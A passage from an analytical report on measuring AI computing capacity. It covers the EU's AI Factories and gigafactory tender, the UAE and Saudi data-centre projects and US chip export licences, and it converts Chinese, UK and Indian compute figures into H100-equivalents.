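The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, runs both the AI Factories and the AI gigafactories programmes. It oversees 19 AI Factories, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). An AI Factory can consist of extra services on an existing supercomputer, so this figure is not a count of new machines.

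Kyosovska and Renda (2025), in *EU Plans for AI (Giga)factories*, a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS, list the hardware that each host had disclosed by late 2025. Six examples show how uneven the information is:

| AI Factory | Hardware | Status in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | About 6,000 nodes with four Nvidia GH200s each | Operating |
| LUMI, Finland | 11,912 AMD MI250X chips | Operating |
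| IT4LIA, Italy | More than 20,000 GPUs | Due from 2026 |
| MeluXina-AI, Luxembourg | At least 2,100 AI chips | Due 2025–2026 |
| Pharos, Greece | 89 petaflops in total, AI share undecided | Starting |
| AI Factory France | "Exascale-class", no chip details | Due around 2026 |

Only the two operating machines, JUPITER and LUMI, come with exact specifications. JUPITER uses the same chip as the UK's Isambard-AI and has more than four times as many. LUMI has half as many chips, and they are an older model, so JUPITER is about five times as fast in FP16.

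Official texts can also get a machine's status wrong. In July 2026, EuroHPC JU counted Alice Recoque, the supercomputer behind the French AI Factory, among the 12 machines it had "already deployed", but in November, EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) said the machine would arrive in 2027.

### What became of the 100,000 chips

In February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced plans for three to five gigafactories with about 100,000 state-of-the-art AI chips each, about four times the maximum of 25,000 planned for an AI Factory. An informal call for interest drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*.

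The formal call opened on 30 July 2026 and allows up to seven sites, in two groups called lots. Each site would grow in two phases. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set the minimum sizes in H100-equivalents and estimate that JUPITER has 24,000 of these. The chip counts below assume a bidder uses Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, which has the second-highest score on the tender's list, just behind a single Rubin chip.

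| Lot and phase | Minimum H100-equivalents | Compared with JUPITER | Vera Rubin chips needed | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lot 1 (four sites), phase 1 | 25,000 | 1.0 times | 3,400 | 15–30 MW, indicative |
| Lot 1, phase 2 | 75,000 | 3.1 times | 10,300 | At least 120 MW |
| Lot 2 (three sites), phase 1 | 40,000 | 1.7 times | 5,500 | 20–50 MW, indicative |
| Lot 2, phase 2 | 100,000 | 4.2 times | 13,800 | At least 150 MW |

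The figure of 100,000 remains only as the minimum for the second phase of Lot 2, and it now refers to H100-equivalents rather than state-of-the-art chips, as it did in 2025. EuroHPC JU expects bidders to install much newer chips than the H100, each of which counts as several H100-equivalents. If the 2025 announcement meant Nvidia's B200, a leading chip at the time, 100,000 of them would come to 320,000 H100-equivalents on the tender's scale, more than three times the minimum now set for the largest sites.

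The call defines a gigafactory as having three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI Factory. Since 75,000 and 100,000 are roughly three and four times JUPITER's 24,000, the Commission could argue that the size relative to the AI Factories has hardly changed. But the thresholds measure performance, not the number of processors. The Commission's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform still describes the first phase of Lot 1 as "at least as many of the most advanced AI processors" as in today's leading AI Factory. That description suggests about 24,000 new chips, but 3,400 would be enough to meet the performance threshold.

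A Lot 2 project needs 75,000 of the 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site. The rest can be elsewhere, even in another country.

Bidders score more points by exceeding these minimums. A Lot 2 bidder earns 5 points for planning 100,000 H100-equivalents in the second phase and 25 points, the maximum, for 200,000 or more. But EU funding stops rising at the lot's ceiling, so the bidder has to finance the additional chips from other sources.

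### How the tender converts chips

Instead of comparing peak speeds in a single number format, EuroHPC JU uses an index that covers seven formats and also rewards fast memory:

1. For each format, the index estimates M, the speed that the chip's memory can support. M is the memory bandwidth multiplied by 1,000 and by a fixed number of operations per byte, such as 0.25 for FP16. It then combines M with the chip's calculating speed C as *P = 1 / (1/M + 1/C)*.
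2. It adds up the results with fixed weights: 5 per cent for FP32, 35 per cent for two 16-bit formats, 37.5 per cent for two 8-bit formats and 22.5 per cent for two 4-bit formats.
3. It divides the sum by 501.08, the H100's own score.

An H100's memory moves 3.35 terabytes a second, so M for FP16 is 3.35 × 1,000 × 0.25, or 838 TFLOPS. With a C of 989 TFLOPS, P is about 453. Repeating this for the other formats, using Nvidia's published speeds without sparsity, gives a total score of 502, within 0.2 per cent of the tender's figure. The H100 baseline therefore excludes sparsity. It seems to use peak speeds, although bidders are instructed to enter speeds that a chip can sustain.

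The index favours newer chips because it gives credit for performance in 4-bit formats, which a B200 supports and an H100 does not. A B200 therefore counts as 3.2 H100s in the tender, though it is only 2.3 times as fast in FP16. Some scores are hard to explain. Nvidia's B300 counts as 3.02 H100s on its own but 4.55 in a GB300 rack system, so a bidder who bought the chips singly would need about 50% more of them to reach the same threshold.

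Even with these oddities, outsiders can recalculate a gigafactory's size from a list of its chips.

### What the public money buys

The EU and its member states would buy "compute access time", which means hours on the machines together with software and support, rather than pay directly for the buildings or chips. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an EU regulation from January 2026 also allowed direct contributions to the cost of the computing equipment, but the tender uses only guaranteed purchases. Companies must therefore finance a site first. Public payments begin once the site has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate, and they continue for five years.

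Public funding could reach €10 billion, half from the EU and half from member states. Most of it isn't yet secure, although the Associated Press's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reported the full amount as an offer of funding. The EU has committed €1 billion for the first phase, and member states must at least match that amount. The remaining €8 billion or so depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028 and on further national contributions.

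The tender also caps the EU's contribution at 17 per cent of what a site spends on computing equipment. A Lot 2 site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the maximum of €1 billion. EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory will require a total investment of "at least EUR 4–5 billion", so a site near the bottom of that range would get less than the maximum.

The tender fixes the budget but not the number of compute hours it will buy, which will depend on the bidders' prices. As a rough estimate, a Lot 1 site with 25,000 H100-equivalents could supply about 1.1 billion H100-equivalent hours in five years. The EU and the host state would together spend €200 million there in the first phase. At €2 an hour, that would buy 100 million hours, or 9 per cent of the site's capacity. For Lot 2 the share would be 11 per cent. Most of a gigafactory's compute would therefore serve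 other customers, unlike the UK's public pool.

### Whose compute would it be?

A gigafactory might be hard to attribute to a single country, even though its location would be clear. The tender requires a lead company under EU control and an operator established in a member state. Other participants can come from a long list of countries that includes the United States, India and the United Arab Emirates. A site in Germany could therefore have American and Emirati investors and run on American chips.

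A gigafactory's largest customer could also be American. The tender allows hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies, to act as anchor customers, which commit early to using a large share of the site. They can run their share independently and sell services from it that don't have to meet the tender's sovereignty conditions. Open Future argues that the companies with enough demand to make a gigafactory viable probably include those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce.

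EU authorities would keep some control. Each site must screen all its users, including those who come through a hyperscaler. A public governance body would have to approve sensitive access agreements with foreign entities and any major change of ownership. These rules could stop an unwanted customer, but they don't specify how to count the chips, so the same hardware could appear in Germany's total, the EU's and an American company's global fleet.

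Cross-border projects make it harder to attribute compute to one country. In one of the tender's examples, a project has 75,000 chips in the lead country and 50,000 in another. An analyst who credited the whole project to the lead country would overstate that country's share by two-thirds. Countries without a gigafactory can also buy computing time, so a state's access to compute could grow without new hardware on its territory.

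National funding pledges are equally hard to add up. Portugal, for example, plans to bid with a site at Sines and offers up to €200 million for computing time, with matching EU money, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). A country's commitment lapses if the EU selects no site there, according to EuroHPC JU's FAQ. The pledges therefore add up to more than states will spend, unless every country that made one wins a site or chooses to support another country's.

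### A call with moving deadlines

The original deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. In October the Commission moved it to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence of low interest, since companies often submit large tenders at the last moment.

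On 5 November, EuroHPC JU extended the deadline a second time, but only for Lot 1. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives the new date as 4 February 2027, to give member states time to complete their budget procedures and commit money. The Lot 2 deadline stayed at 3 December. For technical reasons, bidders in both lots had to resubmit anything they had already entered.

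The Commission had expected to choose the winners around the start of 2027, which is now unrealistic for Lot 1. A consortium has up to 18 months after signing a contract to open its first phase, so one that signed in mid-2027 could open it as late as the end of 2028. The second phase can take up to 12 more months once the EU has released the money. The sites with 75,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents are therefore unlikely to exist before 2029.

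In November Tim Höttges, chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, a likely bidder, said that he was "somewhat disappointed" by the tender, according to Bernhard in *Ausverkauft*. Höttges had expected public customers to use 30 to 35 per cent of a gigafactory's capacity, but now put the maximum at 10 to 15 per cent. His remarks are a better sign of trouble than the empty inbox in October. His earlier range probably reflects the two public contributions of 17 per cent each, which apply only to computing equipment, not to the whole cost. His new maximum is close to the 9 to 11 per cent calculated above.

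Höttges also said that operators would have to keep 60 per cent of their capacity free for the public sector, which would leave expensive machines idle. The basis for this claim is unclear. The tender's 60 per cent figure for Lot 2 is the share of purchased time that goes to development platforms rather than ready-made AI services. Höttges said that his investors couldn't finance the project on the current terms, but he was negotiating in public, so this may not be his final position. Deutsche Telekom had made no investment decision.

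A lack of demand for AI computing in Germany didn't seem to be the obstacle. The company's smaller AI data centre in Munich had sold out within months of opening in February, and it was doubling the number of chips there.

### The Commission's case and the CEPS criticism

The Commission's main argument for the gigafactories is the EU's dependence on foreign technology. The EU imports more than 80 per cent of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Gigafactories would let European companies and researchers train advanced models on computers subject to EU law. The Commission presents public money as a way to reduce investors' risk and expects the €10 billion to attract another €20 billion of private investment.

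Kyosovska and Renda doubt that the EU is building in the right places. They compared the locations of the first 13 AI Factories with data on patents, scientific papers, start-up investment, job vacancies and electricity prices. Most are outside Europe's leading AI centres, and only those in Sweden and Finland have energy prices comparable to US and Chinese prices.

These findings apply less directly to gigafactories. AI Factories grew largely out of existing public supercomputing centres, whereas gigafactory bidders choose their own sites and have to make them profitable. A remote location also matters less when customers can use the machines over a network. Energy prices are a more serious concern. A site drawing 120 megawatts all year would use about 1,050 gigawatt-hours, so each additional cent per kilowatt-hour would cost its operator more than €10 million a year.

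The study's other main concern is reliance on a single supplier, Nvidia. It recommends buying from several chipmakers and funding approaches that need fewer GPUs. It also questions whether Europe should copy, on a smaller scale, the American focus on generative AI.

The Commission has since signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to follow up on the EU's trade deal with the United States. The letters are meant to give gigafactories smooth access to hardware, but they are not orders, so they don't belong in a count of chips. They could reduce dependence on Nvidia but not on the United States, since all three companies are American, as are the designers of all 11 systems on the tender's list. The tender encourages bidders to add European chips in the second phase but doesn't require it.

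### What data centres already have to report

The EU has a separate reporting system for data centres that already operate. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a Commission regulation of 2024, sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report to a European database every year. This threshold is equivalent to about 400 H100s in standard servers and is twice the one in Shanghai's register. The main exemption is for sites that serve only defence or civil protection.

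Operators report each site's owner, operator, location and floor area, along with its installed IT power, energy and water use, waste heat, renewable energy and data traffic. The reporting covers existing private sites as well as public ones, so it is much broader in scope than the gigafactory plan. The Commission publishes only totals and averages for each country and for the EU, and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential.

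Even the confidential reports don't have to include a count of AI chips. They include a measure of server capacity, but it is based on a benchmark designed mainly for ordinary processors, memory and storage. Many operators also rent space to other companies and may not know exactly which chips their tenants have installed. According to Open Future, the Commission's analysis found that new rental space often goes to Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

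Power is a poor substitute for a chip count. A site with 20 megawatts of IT power could have any of these:

- about 40,000 ordinary servers at 500 watts each, and no AI chips
- about 16,000 H100s
- about 12,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, equal to 41,000 H100s on the tender's scale

Deutsche Telekom, for example, announced that expanding its Munich site would bring the site to 20 megawatts but did not disclose how many chips it was adding.

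Floor space is an even weaker indicator of AI computing capacity. One GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts, as much as 48 of the standard racks in China's statistics, so a small hall could hold more AI computing than a large older data centre.

Power and floor space would be more useful together. A site that uses a lot of power in a small area probably has AI chips, and steady use around the clock would make this more likely. An analyst would need figures for individual sites, because national totals mix AI halls with ordinary ones. Chinese operators had to state the number of chips at each site in the 2025 survey. EU operators don't have to, so the Commission couldn't calculate a comparable chip total from its own database.

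## Gulf announcements in megawatts and licensed chips

The Gulf states announce their AI plans in megawatts. The US government also publishes figures for the same projects because the chips fall under US export controls. By early December 2026, builders in Abu Dhabi had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts of the UAE's 5-gigawatt campus but had not finished testing them. Saudi Arabia had announced more power than the UAE but was at an earlier stage.

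### Three sizes of one project

News reports correctly give the size of the Abu Dhabi project as 5 gigawatts, 1 gigawatt or 200 megawatts, depending on how much of it they count. The 200 megawatts are the first part of Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that is itself the first part of the 5-gigawatt UAE–US AI Campus.

| | Whole campus | Stargate UAE | First part of Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
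| Power | 5 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt | 200 megawatts |
| Builder | G42 | G42 | Khazna, a G42 company |
| Announced users | US cloud companies and approved cloud providers | OpenAI and Oracle, as operators | OpenAI and Oracle, as operators |
| Promised date | None at launch | None at launch for the full gigawatt | 2026 |
| Status in December 2026 | Plan under revision | One fifth built, next phase starting | Buildings finished, testing under way |

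Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, according to The Straits Times. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the campus as a regional base from which American cloud companies could serve nearly half the world's population. EnterpriseAM reports that G42 will build the 1-gigawatt cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle will run it on Nvidia's GB300 systems. The launch statements identify the builder and operators but not who will own the chips.

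The term "first phase" causes much of the confusion. In 2025 it usually meant the whole of Stargate UAE, as in The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. In June 2026, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase was expected to operate before the end of the year, which can only have meant the 200 megawatts. Anyone who reads the later reports with the earlier meaning will think the UAE has built five times as much capacity as it has.

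Official texts have also described the planned campus as if it already existed. A week after the ground-breaking, the UAE president's website stated that the full campus "is the largest such deployment outside of the US" (*Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE*, mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025).

### Finished buildings in Abu Dhabi

The first 200 megawatts were probably not running by early December 2026. On 8 December, Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported that two buildings were complete. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, Khazna was only then entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and networks before the site takes on normal work. G42 could still meet its 2026 date if some halls opened in the last weeks of December, but that might leave most of the 200 megawatts unused.

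In May 2026 the UAE's embassy in Washington announced that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived and that more were on the way, in a statement quoted in Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. UAE Preferred's *UAE Receives First Shipment of US Advanced AI Chips* identifies Nvidia as the supplier and links the shipment to projects including Stargate UAE. Neither report gives the number of chips or their destination.

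Khazna's December announcement also covered a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, a different emirate. That site was close to delivery, but it is not part of the campus, so its capacity shouldn't count towards the 200 megawatts.

The 200 megawatts probably cover only the computers, since Telecompaper calls them "computing capacity". The New Arab's estimate of about 100,000 chips also leaves almost no power for cooling, because it is based on 140 kilowatts for each 72-chip server, a figure from the market-research firm TrendForce.

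At full size, the campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole UAE does now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Completing it would therefore require a large expansion of the country's electricity supply, however many chips Washington allowed the UAE to buy.

### The Iran war and the timetable

Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states soon after the war started in February 2026. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that included a map of its supposed location.

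The Emirati government responded by reviewing the whole campus. Four sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that they expected a network of data centres across the country to replace the single site. Officials were also considering air defences, underground halls, and facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. If they adopt these changes, the 5-gigawatt figure could stay the same but cover many sites, some hidden from satellites, instead of one campus.

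No source so far documents a change to the timetable. Two people briefed on the plans expected the first phase to continue with some added protection, but Reuters couldn't determine how the redesign would affect the schedule for the rest. G42 said work was progressing as planned. In October, Nvidia also said its plans for the region had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Both companies have reasons to reassure investors, but the completed buildings support what they say about the first 200 megawatts. The launch statements gave no completion date for the other 4.8 gigawatts, so outsiders can't measure a delay.

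The war also gives governments a reason to keep locations secret. The UAE had published the campus's power, area and main partners but not its exact site, which is near an air base that hosts US troops. An arms-control declaration would normally include the location, which an attacker would also need.

### Humain's plans and orders

Humain is Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. It belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, and the oil company Aramco has a 49 per cent stake. In May 2025 Nvidia announced that Humain would build up to 500 megawatts of AI data centres over five years using several hundred thousand Nvidia GPUs, beginning with 18,000 GB300s.

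Humain has since announced much larger sites. Three 2026 reports by the trade publication MEED cover their construction: *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* and *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*.

| Project | Announced size | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Oxagon, on the Red Sea, with the Saudi company DataVolt | 1.5 gigawatts | Work begun on the first 100 megawatts, September 2026 |
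| Large Humain campus | 6 gigawatts | Infrastructure contractor chosen, September 2026 |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 megawatts, with an option for 200 | Out to tender, October 2026 |
| Expanded Nvidia partnership | Up to 84 megawatts | Installation planned from late 2026 |
| State loan for GPUs | About 25 megawatts | Signed in November 2026 |

These figures can't be added together because they may overlap. The 84 megawatts of Nvidia equipment may go into one of the sites in the table, and the loan may pay for some of the same GPUs. For the 6-gigawatt campus, Humain is using "early contractor involvement", which brings in a builder while the design is still in progress, so the project is less advanced than a contract award might suggest.

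The Nvidia expansion is the only 2026 plan in the table with a chip count. It would add about 27,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). Humain planned to begin installing GB300-generation chips in the fourth quarter of 2026 and newer Vera Rubin systems in 2027. Its announcement did not include a contract value.

The November loans are firmer evidence of what Humain can build soon. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs in a $667M* (2026) reports that a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $293 million for GPUs and up to $373 million for substations and power lines. The GPUs would draw about 25 megawatts, while the grid works could eventually support 1 gigawatt, forty times as much. At the ratio of GPUs to megawatts in Humain's Nvidia plan, 25 megawatts would power about 8,000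 GPUs. Humain may be paying for more GPUs by other means, so the total could be higher.

A gigawatt of grid connection is valuable because power is often the slowest part of a data-centre project to arrange. But the connection can go unused for years, so counting it as AI capacity would overstate what Saudi Arabia has.

There seems to be no public confirmation that the Nvidia chips the US licensed for Humain have arrived, though some may have, since companies don't always announce deliveries. On the available evidence, Saudi Arabia's licensed chips are a stage behind those of the UAE, whose government has announced a first shipment.

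### Export approvals as a second source

US export approvals show how many chips a Gulf buyer may receive, which megawatts don't. The largest figure comes from a Reuters report of May 2025 about a preliminary agreement between the two governments. It would have let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. The approvals and deliveries made public since then are much smaller:

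| Date | Chips | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Up to 500,000 a year | One fifth for G42, the rest for US companies | Reported preliminary agreement |
| September 2025 | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | Microsoft in the UAE | Licensed |
| November 2025 | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | Microsoft in the UAE | Delivered under earlier licences |
| November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each | G42 and Humain | Licensed |
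| May 2026 | "First batch", number not given | UAE | Delivered |

G42's licence covers 35,000 chips, about a third of the 100,000 a year that the reported agreement would have given it. Soliman (2026) called that number modest compared with the roughly 500,000 chips that a gigawatt requires, in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, a policy memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. At that ratio, G42's licensed chips would fill about 70 of the first 200 megawatts. The remaining chips would have to come under other approvals, perhaps those granted to the American operators.

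The wording of the November announcement left even this figure uncertain by a factor of two. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says that both companies may buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" Blackwell chips, which could mean a total shared between them. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reports that Bloomberg understood it as 35,000 each.

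The approvals also use different units. Microsoft's 60,400 is a number of A100s, a much older chip than the GB300. A GB300 is about eight times as fast in FP16, so Microsoft's licence would cover only about 7,500 GB300s, compared with G42's 35,000. Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales* describes an earlier approval in dollars.

A licence sets a maximum, and the buyer may receive far fewer chips or none. For example, US records show approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

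Delays can arise even when both governments want a sale. Middle East AI News reports that the earlier Emirati approval followed months of negotiation, partly over how much the UAE would invest in the United States. Soliman wanted Washington to publish a standard timeline from approval to delivery, since chips lose value as newer models appear. A published timeline would also help outsiders estimate how many licensed chips had arrived.

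The American figures are only partly independent of the Gulf ones. The Commerce Department helped negotiate the deals and promotes them as a way to extend American leadership in AI. When it repeats the UAE's 5-gigawatt figure, it is endorsing a shared plan rather than verifying the number. Its licences are better evidence because they name a buyer and a limit, and the department is legally responsible for them.

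US law generally keeps individual licence applications confidential. The figures for G42, Humain and Microsoft are public because the government or the companies chose to announce them, and other licences may remain unannounced.

The US government probably knows much more than it publishes. It made the November licences conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised to monitor compliance. G42 says it will manage the chips under a security and compliance system that follows US government guidelines, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. If the required reports cover the number and location of the chips, G42 and Humain already give a foreign government much of what a formal declaration would contain. They do so privately, as a condition of purchase, and the US has no duty to report its own chips to them in return. Soliman urged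 the department to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and data-centre operators would know what to expect.

### Buyers that no longer need a licence

The second source became weaker in July 2026, when the US stopped requiring licences for the UAE's most important buyers. The new rule, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took effect on 10 July and allows three groups to import advanced AI chips without one:

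- Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces
- G42 and its cloud company Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* (2026), state-owned companies don't qualify as government agencies, and the exemption doesn't override separate US restrictions on dangerous end uses and users.

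The rule doesn't limit how many chips approved buyers can import, so new licence figures for G42, OpenAI or Oracle are unlikely as the first buildings fill up. The Commerce Department expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year. It expects no change in electronic export filings, so US officials should still see shipments that leave the United States. But those filings are not public, and they may not include servers shipped directly from Asian factories to the Gulf. The rule also doesn't specify whether the reporting conditions from November 2025 apply to chips bought without a licence.

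The war threatened the campus, but in the same year it also seems to have helped the UAE obtain this treatment, which made the campus's chips easier to import. The rule's text praises the country's "key role" in advancing American interests during the US campaign against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report, also connected the rule to the UAE's growing importance in American strategy towards Iran.

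G42's and Core42's exemptions expire on 6 April 2027 unless the U.S. government extends them. The two companies must become "U.S. companies" by then or apply for a new approval. The rule doesn't define the term. In July, G42 was already considering selling some shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026).

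The rule did not change Humain's position. According to *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (Combs, 2026), the Commerce Department finalised another AI export rule in November, so the licensing system may not be settled.

### Whose capacity is it?

American companies are likely to use most of the computing power at the Abu Dhabi campus. The Commerce Department reserved it for American cloud companies and approved providers, and the reported chip agreement gave US companies four-fifths of the imports. Saudi Arabia has a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. Of the 84 megawatts in Humain's expanded Nvidia deal, 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain's partner DataVolt says it wants to export computing power from NEOM, the Red Sea development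 that includes Oxagon, according to Martin's *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (2026).

The answer therefore depends on whether an analyst is measuring location, control or ownership. If the UAE imported 500,000 chips in a year under the reported terms, all of them would be in the country, but G42 would receive only 100,000. In Clancy and Naugle's terms, the UAE would control at most 20 per cent of that year's chips. If G42 then became an American company, the UAE's share by ownership would be even lower, although the chips would still be in the country. As with the EU's gigafactories, many of the same chips could also appear in American companies' worldwide totals.

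The Gulf states are only partly free to use their computing power as they choose, which is what "sovereign" usually suggests. They control the land and electricity, their courts have authority over the data centers, and they could shut them down. But a government that seized the buildings would not automatically gain the operators' software and models, and it could expect no more chips from the United States. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, according to The Straits Times.

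Dependence on one supplier reduces that freedom further. In *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, Hancock (2026) describes the region's plans as a huge bet on Nvidia and warns that the company's upheaval in November 2026 could complicate them.

The arrangement gives the UAE access to AI as well as rent. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, has said that the finished 1-gigawatt cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. EnterpriseAM also reports a plan for nationwide access to ChatGPT. The UAE would have these benefits for as long as the American companies and their government continued to provide the service.

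The chips most clearly under Emirati control may be the hardest for outsiders to count. Since July 2026, Emirati ministries and armed forces have been able to import advanced chips without a licence, and they have no commercial reason to announce how many they buy. A foreign government concerned about military uses of AI would probably care more about those chips than about the ones OpenAI operates at the campus near Abu Dhabi, but the UAE's gigawatt figure covers only that campus.

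## Converting the figures to one scale

China reported 1,590 exaflops of AI computing at the end of 2025, and the UK aims to have 420 "AI exaflops" by 2030. As published, China's figure is 3.8 times the UK's. But the same chip scores four times as high in the UK's unit as in China's, so China's figure is about 15 times the UK's when both are converted to the same number format.

Converting every figure to H100-equivalents avoids this mistake. Governments leave out so many details, however, that the result for each country is a range.

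### The two formulas

A figure in operations per second needs one division:

*H100-equivalents = stated speed ÷ speed of one H100 in the same number format*

The H100's speed is 989 TFLOPS in FP16 without sparsity, 1,979 in FP8 without sparsity, and 3,958 in FP8 with it.

Nvidia's product page lists the H100's FP16 speed as 1,979 TFLOPS, marked with an asterisk. According to an Nvidia datasheet (2024), starred speeds include sparsity, and the chip is half as fast without it. Anyone who overlooks the asterisk will halve China's total. The chip version also affects the total, because the H100 NVL, listed on the same product page, is about 16 per cent slower than the SXM version used here.

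A figure in megawatts needs two steps:

*chips = power available to the computers ÷ power per chip*

*H100-equivalents = chips × speed of one chip relative to an H100*

Power per chip has to include the chip's share of the server around it. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the figure at 1,275 watts with that share included. Epoch AI then adds a median of 14 per cent for other IT equipment, with a range of 0 to 35 per cent. If the published megawatts cover the whole site, the analyst must first divide them by 1.1 to 1.7 to remove cooling and electrical losses.

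A list of chips, like India's, needs only the last multiplication.

### China and the UK

China's current series is in FP16. A Xinhua dispatch on the national statistics office's website uses that label for the ministry's June 2026 total. It is unclear whether the speeds include sparsity, so the table shows both possibilities.

| Chinese figure | H100-equivalents without sparsity | With sparsity |
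|---|---|---|
| 1,590 EFLOPS, end of 2025 | 1.61 million | 0.80 million |
| 2,592 EFLOPS, end of September 2026 | 2.62 million | 1.31 million |
| 9,800 EFLOPS, target for 2030 | 9.91 million | 4.95 million |

The lower numbers would be right only if every operator had reported the doubled speed. Owners of older chips such as Nvidia's V100 couldn't have, because those chips lack the feature that doubles it. The true figures are therefore probably closer to the higher numbers.

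If MIIT switched to FP8 with sparsity before 2030, 2.5 million H100-equivalents would be enough to reach its 9,800 EFLOPS.

For the UK figures, the right divisor is 3,958 TFLOPS per H100, based on the number format inferred from Isambard-AI's specifications. The 420 AI exaflops that DSIT plans for 2030 then come to about 106,000 H100-equivalents, and the 2025 baseline of 21 AI exaflops comes to about 5,300.

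The result could still change depending on how the government measures the future machines. If it measured all the new capacity in a 4-bit format with sparsity, it could reach its target of 420 with about 56,000 H100-equivalents. If it stopped counting sparsity, it would need about 207,000, but it has no obvious reason to make the target harder to reach.

The comparison between China and the UK also depends heavily on the dates:

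| Comparison | Ratio as published | Ratio in one format |
|---|---|---|
| China at the end of 2025, UK target for 2030 | 3.8 | 15 |
| China's target for 2030, UK target for 2030 | 23 | 93 |
| China at the end of 2025, UK in 2025 | 76 | 303 |

Dates affect this ratio more than number formats do. Correcting for format multiplies the ratio by four, from 3.8 to 15, and replacing the UK's target with its 2025 capacity multiplies it by another 20.

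### India

India's portal table lists the types of chip, so there is no need to guess a number format. The speeds below are in FP16, or the similar 16-bit format that Google's chips use, without sparsity.

| Chip | Number | TFLOPS per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16,496 | 989 | 16,500 |
| Nvidia H200 | 7,916 | 989 | 7,900 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8,192 | 2,250 | 18,600 |
| Google Trillium | 5,548 | 918 | 5,100 |
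| Nvidia L4 | 1,608 | 121 | 200 |
| Other types | 5,321 | 121 to 1,307 (assumed) | 700 to 7,000 |
| Total | 45,081 | | About 49,000 to 55,000 |

The "other types" range from small chips to AMD's MI300X, which is about a third faster than an H100. Even if all of them were as slow as an L4, the pool's 45,081 chips would together be faster than 45,081 H100s, because the B200s make up 18 per cent of the chips but provide at least a third of the combined speed.

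The choice of scale has a similar effect. India's B200s alone would count as about 26,000 H100-equivalents on the scale in the EU's gigafactory tender.

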